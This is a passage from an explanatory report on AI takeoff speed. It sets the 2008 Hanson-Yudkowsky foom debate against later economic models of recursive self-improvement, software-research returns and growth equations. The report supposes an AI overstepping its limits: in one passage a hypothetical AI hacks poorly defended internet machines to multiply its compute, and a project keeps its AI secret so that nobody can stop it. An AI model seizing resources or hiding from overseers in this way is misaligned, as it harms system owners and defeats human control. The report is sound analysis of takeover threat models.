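# How parameterized takeoff models changed the qualitative debate about AI takeoff

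## What the takeoff debate is about and what a takeoff model contains

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that does some human cognitive work to AI that far exceeds humans at all of it. Researchers disagree about how long it will last. Once AI systems do much of AI research, progress that would otherwise have taken several decades might still take decades, or only years or weeks. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The foreword to their collected exchange describes the question as whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. The participants called that outcome "foom", meaning a takeoff that lasts hours to months and is driven by an AI improving itself. "Hard takeoff" means the same thing.

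The 2008 argument relied mostly on verbal reasoning and historical comparisons. Economists and AI researchers have since built mathematical models that calculate the speed of takeoff. The question has also become more practical. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

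### Warning time and power

The speed of takeoff matters because defences take time to build. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. There would be time for that work in a ten-year takeoff but not in a six-week one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that faster progress means larger jumps between model releases, so society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

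Speed also affects who holds power. Suppose one developer has a three-month lead over its nearest rival at the current pace of research. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold three months before the rival's does, the leader makes as much progress in those three months as it would have made in two and a half years at the old pace. Ord expects such a widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, and Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one.

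None of this is certain even if AI research does accelerate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may copy new capabilities quickly enough to keep each other in check, and that superhuman systems may still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. A model of how fast AI progresses therefore doesn't necessarily show how fast the world would change.

### The parts of a model

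A takeoff model has to define when takeoff starts and ends. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defines it as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that pays for human labour, so the 20% threshold corresponds to work worth about $10 trillion a year. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* starts takeoff later, at human-level AI, and ends it at superintelligence. A forecaster who expects a three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense and another who expects a takeoff of a few months in Bostrom's sense may therefore expect the same course of events.

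**Recursive self-improvement** is AI contributing to the research that produces better AI, whether or not progress accelerates as a result. One example is a language model writing some of the training code for its successor. Ord uses this broad definition, which includes cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. Other writers reserve the term for full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found the usage so inconsistent that they based their analysis in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* on "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, meaning that AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. By the broad definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, but we can infer very little from that about how fast takeoff will be.

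AI improves through better **software** or through more and better **hardware**. Software here means nearly everything except the chips, including training methods, data, model architecture and the tools around the model. According to an OpenAI analysis cited in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. That gain came from software, so it didn't require new chips.

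The split between software and hardware matters because a developer can use better software in research almost at once, while better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. Much of the recent modelling therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone makes AI progress accelerate in a self-reinforcing way while the stock of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson note that such an explosion would soon make rules that track AI development by counting computing power out of date. Hardware also has feedback loops, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat chip technology and chip production as separate loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

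**Effective compute** is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, which puts hardware and software on one scale. In an illustration from the Open Philanthropy report, one arithmetic operation used in training with 2025 software might do as much as ten with 2020 software. A developer that triples its chips while its algorithms become twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. In a measured case, Cunningham and colleagues state that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700.

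The multiplication assumes, though, that a gain in efficiency is worth the same in a small training run as in a huge one. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has so far helped large runs more than small ones. If that bias is inherent in algorithms, new ones will bring smaller gains when the supply of chips is fixed, as it is assumed to be in a software intelligence explosion. But the bias may instead be a by-product of what researchers looked for while their supply of chips was growing.

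A **production function** is a rule for turning inputs into an output. For example, a laboratory's monthly progress might equal the square root of the product of its number of researchers and its number of computers. With 100 of each, it makes 100 units of progress. With 400 researchers and 100 computers, it makes 200. If progress instead equals whichever number is smaller, the extra 300 researchers add nothing. Much of the argument over whether a shortage of compute would hold back automated research is about which of these rules AI research resembles more.

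An **elasticity** is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Under the square-root rule, the elasticity of progress to researchers is one half, so 1% more researchers produce about 0.5% more progress. The *elasticity of substitution* instead measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is near 0, the scarcer input limits progress, and when it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other.

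Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of AI progress joins two production functions in a loop. The first turns human labour and AI capability into better algorithms, and the second turns algorithms and training compute into AI capability. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives the strength of the feedback, which is how much a given improvement in algorithms adds to the rate of further improvement by making AI more capable.

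Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so modellers use **Monte Carlo simulation**. They give each parameter a range, draw a random value from each range, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose takeoff requires effective compute to grow by some factor between ten and a hundred million. If one run draws a factor of one hundred and effective compute triples each year, takeoff lasts about four years. If another draws a factor of one million with the same annual growth, takeoff lasts twelve and a half years. The spread of results is the forecast. Davidson's simulation for Open Philanthropy, which has many more parameters, gave a median of 2.9 years. The spread reflects how unsure the modeller is, and running the model more times does not make a guessed range more accurate.

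Takeoff models differ a good deal in what they include, so two models can give different answers because they describe different situations. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) has four parameters: the initial speed-up from automating research, the returns to software research, the diminishing returns to adding parallel researchers, and the distance to the limits of what software can do. It leaves out hardware research and growth in spending on compute. Davidson's 2023 model includes both, along with the effects of partial automation. Davidson and Houlden present their narrower scope as a trade-off for treating the software loop more carefully.

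### Turning a claim into a number

Parameterizing a dispute means replacing a claim in words with a quantity on which the claim depends. For example, the statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Whether it does depends on whether each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find. Recent models express this balance as the returns to software research, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If research is fully automated and there is no other bottleneck, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

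Two people can now disagree more usefully. One thinks *r* is about 1.4, which is what the averages that Chan and colleagues use imply. By their arithmetic, each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. The other thinks *r* is 0.7. In the same equation, with ideas getting harder to find at the same rate, each doubling would take about 23% longer than the last, so progress would slow. Without having to settle what intelligence is, each can estimate *r*, with a margin of error, from historical data on how fast research effort grew and how fast software improved.

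Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky (2013) asked for this sort of work in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He proposed translating each stance into growth curves that relate investment to output, then stating which historical observations would rule out a given curve and making any remaining assumptions explicit. He thought most of the benefit would come from writing down how each argument works so that others could inspect it, and he did not expect precise forecasts.

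The form of the equation is also a choice, and a reader who looks only at the parameter values will miss it. The usual equation makes the growth of AI capability proportional to capability raised to some power. Ord shows that under this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If growth is instead proportional to capability multiplied by its logarithm, capability still outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity. So people who agree about every measurement can still disagree about takeoff because they chose different curves. Ord objects that a conclusion that appears to rest on the parameter can depend mostly on the choice of curve.

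### Resolved or renamed

A crux is a question whose answer would change the conclusion of at least one party to a disagreement. A parameter may resolve a crux, or it may just give an old quarrel a new name. Three questions help to tell which has happened:

1. Do both sides accept the quantity as a statement of their disagreement?
2. Can it be measured?
3. Has measurement changed anyone's view?

A crux counts as resolved only if the answer to all three is yes.

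Getting both sides of a debate to accept a parameter as a fair description of their views is harder than it looks. Yudkowsky borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a uranium pile produces. He sorted positions on AI by the equivalent return on reinvested intelligence. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement fizzles; if it is slightly above 1, the world economy speeds up gradually; and if it is far above 1, there is an explosion. He attributed the gradual view to Hanson but added in a footnote that Hanson had not confirmed this as a fair representation, so a measurement of *k* would not have committed Hanson to any conclusion.

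It also matters who accepts a quantity, because the participants in the debate change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the leading defender of a gradual takeoff is now Paul Christiano, who revisited some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 post and added new ones. A quantity that Christiano accepts may not measure what Hanson meant.

Some quantities could in principle be measured, but only a few companies have the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues want to know what share of research spending AI developers devote to running AI systems that do research, but they found no public data on it. Estimates of other quantities are too imprecise to be conclusive. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals for *r* in three subfields of AI research, and two of the three include values both above and below 1.

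A forecaster who moves even partway, say from 60% to 40%, after seeing a new estimate of a quantity was relying on that quantity. If the forecaster instead finds a new reason for the same conclusion, their view depended on something else, and the search for the crux has to start again. Following Yudkowsky's steps toward formality would not expose this problem, since people can state a position with explicit curves and assumptions but hold it for other reasons.

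### From the 2008 debate to the 2026 calibrations

- **2008:** Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the likelihood of foom on the blog Overcoming Bias, in posts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
- **2013:** Yudkowsky recast the dispute as an open problem about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in better intelligence.
- **2020:** Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train AI able to transform the economy, and when developers could afford it.
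- **2023:** Davidson's compute-centric model for Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's framework from the date of such AI to the speed of takeoff.
- **2025:** Eth and Davidson argued from historical data that returns to software research are probably high enough for progress to accelerate, while Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can substitute for experimental compute, with results that Cunningham and colleagues call inconclusive.
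- **2026:** Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many AI benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive, and put the actual gain at about 9%, using a survey figure that they consider too high.

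## What Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to end up doing most of the world's thinking, and both thought a single AI might suddenly outgrow everyone else. They disagreed about how likely this was. When they debated again, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, Hanson said the chance was small, though large enough that somebody ought to work on it, while Yudkowsky saw very strong reason to expect it.

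In "Recursive Self-Improvement", one of the posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky predicted that the rise in AI capability would be fast and local (inside one system). He remarked that most critics objected to "fast", but Hanson objected to "local". Their posts mix five disagreements: how strongly self-improvement compounds, whether intelligence rests on a few insights or on a large amount of content, how large the gap is between ordinary and exceptional human ability, whether one project could outgrow the world, and how anyone should forecast such things.

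### Doubling times and takeoff times

Hanson based his forecast on economic history. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode, the economy doubles at a steady interval. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson dates the start of foraging with culture to a few million years ago, farming to about ten thousand years ago and industry to a few hundred years ago.

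Each mode of growth, from foraging to farming to industry, multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time of days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he made a more testable prediction that within a century or so the economy would take five years to switch to doubling every month or faster.

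Hanson expected fast growth, with an economy that doubled every month and so grew about four-thousandfold in a year. Astral Codex Ten summarizes his view as a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. The summary is more accurate about how widely he expected growth to spread than about how fast he expected it to be.

Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. In "What I Think, If Not Why", written near the end of the debate, he loosened this and said that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. He measured time in computer steps and considered the whole range from a week to a century narrow, since a processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. Hanson pointed out that two years might matter a great deal to everyone else, because if the AI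 became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that projects had kept secrets for two years before.

They also measured growth in different units. In "What Core Argument?" Hanson, who was measuring capability by something like economic output, took Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. The world's population is roughly ten orders of magnitude larger than one person, and the AI would start out far less capable than one person. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected programmers to spend some number of years bringing an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it mastered molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. He expected growth on Hanson's scale to begin only after that.

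### How strongly self-improvement compounds

Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection built the human brain, and human brains then produced science and technology, but nobody has yet used that science to redesign the brain. He argued that an AI that can rewrite its own code can improve the algorithms it thinks with. Suppose a programmer asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI already uses such an algorithm itself. It can install the new version and take on the next problem with a better memory.

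He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, and sketched the difference in simple equations, though he did not think they could describe a real AI. Human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially while brains stayed the same. If the brains improved as well, he expected growth either to far outpace an exponential or to stop because each improvement yielded too little. A takeoff at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to pass through it.

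Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement stopping. An optimizing compiler is a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. It can speed itself up by rewriting its own code, perhaps by 50%, but only once. Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, modified some of its own rules of thumb, used them to make a few further improvements and then stopped. Yudkowsky argued that both programs were far too weak to keep improving themselves.

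"Hard Takeoff" adds that extra hardware might turn slow self-improvement into fast self-improvement. In its example, an AI that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements gains ten thousand times as much computing power by breaking into badly defended machines on the internet. Even if that made it improve only ten times faster, every later improvement to its code would run on all the new hardware. Jumps like this persuaded Yudkowsky that no mathematics could predict how a hard takeoff would unfold, so he made only qualitative predictions. His 2013 call for explicit growth curves was therefore a considerable change of approach.

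Hanson answered that economists already knew of many feedback loops in which one kind of growth makes another easier. For example, a larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport lets industries work on a larger scale. Dozens of such loops usually add up to steady exponential growth, because diminishing returns act on all of them. A model that includes only two quantities that speed each other up can show growth going to infinity.

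Hanson also cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. Hanson could hardly imagine a better setting for runaway improvement, yet the team did not become radically productive even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

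In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson parodied the claim that growth must either stall or explode. His imagined start-up surveys many models of demand for its product, finds that nearly all of them imply either failure or profits of billions, and asks for a million dollars on the strength of a 0.1% chance of the billions. The survey is worthless because it counts models and doesn't account for how rarely such investments pay off. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google existed, so no universal law prevented explosive growth. He also thought that many of the diminishing returns in human economies came from bad incentives and regulation, which would not affect a single mind. Hanson replied that any improver takes the easiest gains first.

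In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the statistician Olle Häggström found the Engelbart case harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky did. He supposed that writing takes up 2% of research and that an AI's own thinking would take up 90%. A better word processor soon stops helping because the other 98% of the work goes on as before. The same could happen to the AI, only later. If the remaining 10% of research kept its old pace, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only ten times faster. The AI might find ways to speed up that 10% as well, but Häggström was not sure that Yudkowsky had shown why it would.

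### A few insights or a great deal of content

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. A small team could in principle find a few missing insights and leap ahead. Hanson thought that a mind's capability comes mostly from content, the many particular things it knows, which a team can't acquire through sudden insight.

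Both men appealed to Lenat. Yudkowsky admired Lenat's program Eurisko and thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand until it knew enough to read and learn for itself. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson said that anyone who thought so highly of Eurisko should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. If architecture was overrated, a takeoff that depended on a better architecture was less plausible. Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense, so Hanson didn't expect human-level AI soon by that route either.

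Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English word in the system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. He said the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with strings attached to other strings. Hanson objected that the same substitution would also ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, so failing the test did not prove a lack of knowledge. He didn't think anyone knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was a good first step toward stronger abilities.

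Hanson later used cities to make the case for content. New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how millions of people and businesses fit together, and nobody fully understands why it works. A planner with a brilliant theory of cities could not build a rival in the desert and expect everyone to move there, because a city works by getting a great many details right. He thought minds also depend on many details, and that they improve gradually because nobody knows enough to redesign so many interdependent parts at once.

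At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that humanity needed about ten more insights the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this was an intuition from reading the field. In support, he cited the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of data. He estimated that at least 90% of it is junk, and only some of the rest concerns the brain. This suggests that the brain's initial design is compact, but it does not show how much an adult has had to learn to be useful, and Hanson thought an AI would lack that learning.

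### From ordinary to exceptional ability

Yudkowsky thought an AI that had reached the level of an ordinary person would be close to surpassing everyone. He argued that the training in rational thinking available in 2008 could not turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein, which showed how much a few minor genetic quirks of brain design can do. He drew the same conclusion from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same anatomy, but only humans build technological civilizations. Natural selection produced this difference without a thousandfold increase in genes or brain size.

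Yudkowsky concluded that the search for better minds had not run into diminishing returns by the time it reached humans, and that it would be odd if the returns ran out just there. He therefore expected that an AI that had improved itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human would not then get stuck. He also saw a lot of room for improvement above human level. People lose so much time to red herrings, pet theories and breaks that he guessed removing the waste would speed up scientific thought at least a thousandfold.

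Hanson said that he did not yet understand the argument from brain sizes and that a factor of four was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. He said that if Yudkowsky had discovered that evolution did not face diminishing returns, he should publish the finding, though a journal would want more analysis. Hanson also argued that seeing flaws in human thinking does not mean anyone can fix them quickly, just as a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

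Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as ability. The chimpanzee comparison is about the design of a single brain, whereas Hanson was asking when a machine could do more than a civilization of billions. Even if a small difference in brain design made Einstein far more capable than his neighbours, he could not have produced more than the rest of the world combined.

### One project against the world

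Hanson gave his fullest picture of the future in "Emulations Go Foom". He expected the decisive invention to be whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular person's brain and run it as software. Dozens of groups would try to build an emulation when an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. After one succeeded, money would pour into its rivals. Hanson could imagine only a few workable methods, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then have to cut costs through thousands of small improvements, win regulatory approval and find customers. It would be strongly tempted to start selling early, even at the risk of leaking its methods.

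Hanson argued that past takeovers depended on how easily knowledge leaked to others. Humans displaced other primates because those primates couldn't copy human innovations. Farming could be copied, and in the 2011 debate he estimated that about half of its spread came from farmers moving into new territory and half from locals who copied them and intermarried. Edinburgh, where he placed the start of the Industrial Revolution, gained something from being early but didn't take over the world. He saw no reason to expect AI projects to leak less knowledge than farmers did.

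Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, thought that copying minds would help the leader more than its rivals. A project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them. The copies would start with the same aims and form a more cohesive cartel than any in history. He thought a government that understood this would nationalize the project. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also thought that a profit-seeking firm would choose whom to scan by skill and sanity rather than loyalty.

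Yudkowsky was more concerned with AI that programmers write from scratch. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he wrote that AI projects in 2008 traded little with each other. The makers of a chess program could obtain a database of old games, but they could not buy another program's understanding of chess and add it to their own. Even two copies of the same program would store what they learned about apples in different forms if they learned it separately. Changes to an AI's own code would be even harder to share, so most of the gains from self-improvement would stay in the system that made them.

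Yudkowsky then granted Hanson the opposite case, a whole economy of AI systems that freely exchange improvements. He argued that humans would still fall behind, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a biological brain and an emulated brain would be little easier to upgrade. This reply addresses whether humans would benefit from sharing among AI systems more than whether one project would win.

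The two also disagreed about whether it was wise to talk like this. Hanson argued in "Total Tech Wars" that people can turn any large technology into an all-out conflict merely by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of some technologies. In his view, if progress is smooth, nobody pulls far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is somewhat steep, the result depends on whether the leaders share their discoveries, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. If it contains cliffs, a single discovery can give one project the option of taking over, whatever the others expected. He put nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third. Hanson said he had not yet seen the argument for the cliffs.

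By 2011 the disagreement had a nickname, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson compared the scenario to the story of Captain Nemo, who invents a whole submarine technology with a handful of companions in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, and said that nothing like it had happened in history. Yudkowsky said that AI projects resembled species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species. Both comparisons depend on how quickly one project can absorb another's improvements, which neither man had measured. Yudkowsky allowed that sharing might become easier but left it to his opponents to show that it would.

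### Tested abstractions or causal models

A dispute about evidence underlay the other four. In "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued that because theories are easy to invent, people should check them on familiar cases with plenty of data before relying on them for distant ones. He thought growth economics had passed such checks, because hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing its models with each other and with data. Yudkowsky was asking readers to trust his own new theories about a subject where nobody could test them.

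In "Underconstrained Abstractions," Yudkowsky answered that past data often fit several theories equally well. His example came from growth economics, where some models assume that new ideas come from combining old ones. If ideas are combined three at a time, 100 of them yield 161,700 possible combinations. That is more than anyone can explore, so progress in these models depends on the number of people exploring. But then the data support only the claim that ideas outnumber the people available to work on them. Any other account of where ideas come from would fit equally well if it implied the same surplus, and the accounts might make very different predictions once machines did the exploring.

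Yudkowsky preferred to predict how a process would behave by reasoning about its parts. A person who knows some biochemistry can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought that someone who understood how an AI improves itself could likewise predict things that no earlier event resembled. Hanson replied that this was only one of many ways to use an abstraction. A hammer can be considered by its weight, its price or its place in a story, and which is useful depends on the question.

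Yudkowsky also questioned whether Hanson followed his own rule. Hanson had written a model of an economy with machine workers, and Yudkowsky complained that it treated them as ever cheaper labour and ignored that they might think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson replied that the simplest growth models use a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed.

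Yudkowsky did not accept that the number of researchers and their speed were interchangeable. He argued that a hundred times as many researchers would not achieve what the original group could in a hundred times as many years, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. Hanson conceded that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed separately. This was the closest they came to building a model together. Later modellers represented the point with a parameter, λ, which measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel.

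### Where the exchange stalled

Hanson and Yudkowsky each thought the other's choice of comparison assumed the conclusion. Hanson grouped AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that calling all of these "singularities" nearly settled the argument by itself. He thought only the beginning of life and the rise of human intelligence were comparable in scale. Hanson asked why anyone should accept that list. When they met in 2011, Yudkowsky was still complaining that Hanson's use of the word begged the question. Astral Codex Ten calls this sort of exchange "reference class tennis" because there are enough possible comparisons for each side to keep answering with another.

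Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's view against history. He took Yudkowsky to mean that growth jumps most when the process doing the inventing changes. In that case, the largest jumps should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. Yudkowsky denied holding so simple a view. He said an ordinary innovation could have a huge effect if it opened up enough new possibilities. That was reasonable, but it meant that a list of past jumps could no longer be evidence against his view.

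Yudkowsky's firmest claims were about the future. He said his analysis ruled out an AI that programmers push smoothly past human level without setting off an intelligence explosion. It also ruled out an economy of specialized AI systems that together match human abilities while none does so alone. Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling could also be proved wrong, but he had allowed a century for it to come true. None of these predictions could be tested in 2008, so they could not change anyone's mind then.

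Hanson and Yudkowsky may have disagreed partly because they were describing different events. James Miller, the other guest contributor, suggested that Hanson was describing the world just after the first emulations and Yudkowsky the world after an intelligence explosion, and that both could be right if enough time passed between the two. Hanson had noted in June 2008 that neither of them claimed full AI would be the next big innovation.

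In 2011 Yudkowsky said it was embarrassing that he and Hanson still disagreed. Both knew a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which says that two ideally rational people who know each other's estimates must end up agreeing. Häggström points out that the theorem requires both people to have started from the same assumptions about what is probable, and that nobody can say which starting assumptions are correct. Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book and thought Hanson had too little growth data to extrapolate from, but he did not claim to know who was right.

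The debate continued as new evidence appeared. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, lists a 2017 post in which Yudkowsky related the debate to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It also lists a reply from Hanson, who asked what evidence the program gave about the complexity of general AI.

The table below pairs each of the five claims with the closest quantity in later models. The mapping in the last column is this report's, not Hanson's or Yudkowsky's.

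| Claim in dispute | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Later quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly self-improvement compounds | Many loops already exist, and diminishing returns keep growth exponential | An AI that redesigns itself will either stall or explode | Returns to software research (*r*), with 1 as the threshold |
| Insights or content | Capability needs a large stock of accumulated detail | About ten more deep insights may be enough | No direct equivalent; models use the effective compute needed to train a given AI |
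| From ordinary to exceptional ability | Brain sizes don't rule out diminishing returns | A small change in design makes a large difference | Effective-compute gap, which measures a range of tasks and not of people |
| One project against the world | Leaks and trade keep the leader's advantage modest | Improvements stay in the system that makes them | No standard quantity; the leader's head start in months comes closest |
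| How to forecast | Use abstractions that economists have tested on familiar cases | Reason from the inner workings of the new process | None; the dispute survives in the choice of equations and of data |

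## How recursive self-improvement became an equation with a threshold

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote an equation for a system that improves itself. It is close to the one modellers use now, but it has no term for how quickly ideas become harder to find. With that term added, self-improvement can slow down as well as explode, with a threshold between the two outcomes.

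### The 2008 equation

Yudkowsky started from Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. Leaving out constants, he wrote computing speed as s = e^t, where t is calendar time. He then pointed out that a model in which computing speed depends on how much thinking researchers have done fits the historical record equally well, because researchers' brains have always run at the same speed, so each calendar year has contained one year of thinking. He found this model more plausible, since the researchers cause the progress.

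The two readings give different predictions if the researchers are themselves software running on the chips they design. Let y be the total time that they have experienced. Computing speed is then s = e^y. But y also accumulates at the rate s, because researchers on chips that are twice as fast get through two years of work in one calendar year. So

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at the finite time C. If we treat the growth as a series of discrete doublings, the first takes eighteen months. The second also takes eighteen months of experienced time but only nine calendar months, and the third takes four and a half calendar months. Because each doubling takes half the calendar time of the one before, any number of them fits into three years.

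Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He wanted to show how using computers differs from running on them, so he proposed giving the researchers better chips and seeing how much faster they progress. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had sealed computers from 2018, the next doubling might take seventeen months instead of eighteen. If the engineers ran on the chips, getting chips six doublings ahead would make them progress 64 times faster.

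Some readers thought Yudkowsky had underestimated the feedback at Intel. One argued that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Another, who had worked at Intel, thought the length of a design cycle would scale closely with computing power. Yudkowsky admitted in reply that he had not known how much Intel relied on physical simulations, though nobody in the exchange had measured the feedback.

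Hanson questioned what the equation proved. He wrote that if "recursive" means that growth accelerates, it is an open question whether sped-up researchers are recursive. If it means that several factors reinforce each other in a loop, the loop might not accelerate, and he knew of loops that did not. He also called the model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

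Yudkowsky replied that adding recursion meant replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). Hanson answered that this left unclear which AI systems would make that replacement. He also asked how Engelbart's team could have been "not recursive enough", as Yudkowsky had claimed, if a system either had the property or lacked it. Yudkowsky compared Engelbart to an investor whose bonds paid too little to buy many more bonds. This comparison treated recursion as a matter of degree, but his equation had no parameter to represent that degree.

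He did accept that feedback need not lead to an explosion. A self-improving system whose output is flat could be stuck for a billion years, and he added that with sublinear returns the self-driven version would be slower than the original. That last claim is too strong. One of his examples, y = log t, rises more and more slowly, but its self-driven counterpart, dy/dt = log y, rises faster than a straight line from any starting point above 1. Feedback speeds up the growth in this case, though y still never reaches infinity in finite time. Whether feedback causes an explosion depends on the shape of F, and he gave no way in the post to measure it.

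### Earlier versions

The idea was more than twenty years old by then. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Once machines do as much computer science as that whole community, the halving time drops to two years. He expressed the loop as two equations:

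dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the research community, counting humans and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. R is the rate of spending on machines, and the constant a sets the four-year halving time. A larger community makes computing cheaper, so the same spending adds more machine researchers. For any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a finite date.

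The date depends on spending, but less than proportionally. Solomonoff calculated that if a year's budget at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community, infinity arrives after 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that budget, it arrives after 21.51 years. His own forecast used a tenth of the first budget, or $10 million a year starting around 2025, which gives about eleven years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

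Yudkowsky described a simpler series in a 1996 essay. Computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hanson criticized the argument, and Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998) that he had meant it as an illustration. He wrote that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever, and that the scenario also ignored gains in intelligence, as opposed to speed. The two men had thus argued about this loop ten years before their debate on Overcoming Bias.

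All of these versions assume that a fixed group of researchers, working at a fixed speed, would improve computers by the same percentage every year, so each doubling is no harder than the last. With that assumption, almost any feedback from computers to research leads to infinity.

### Difficulty enters the argument

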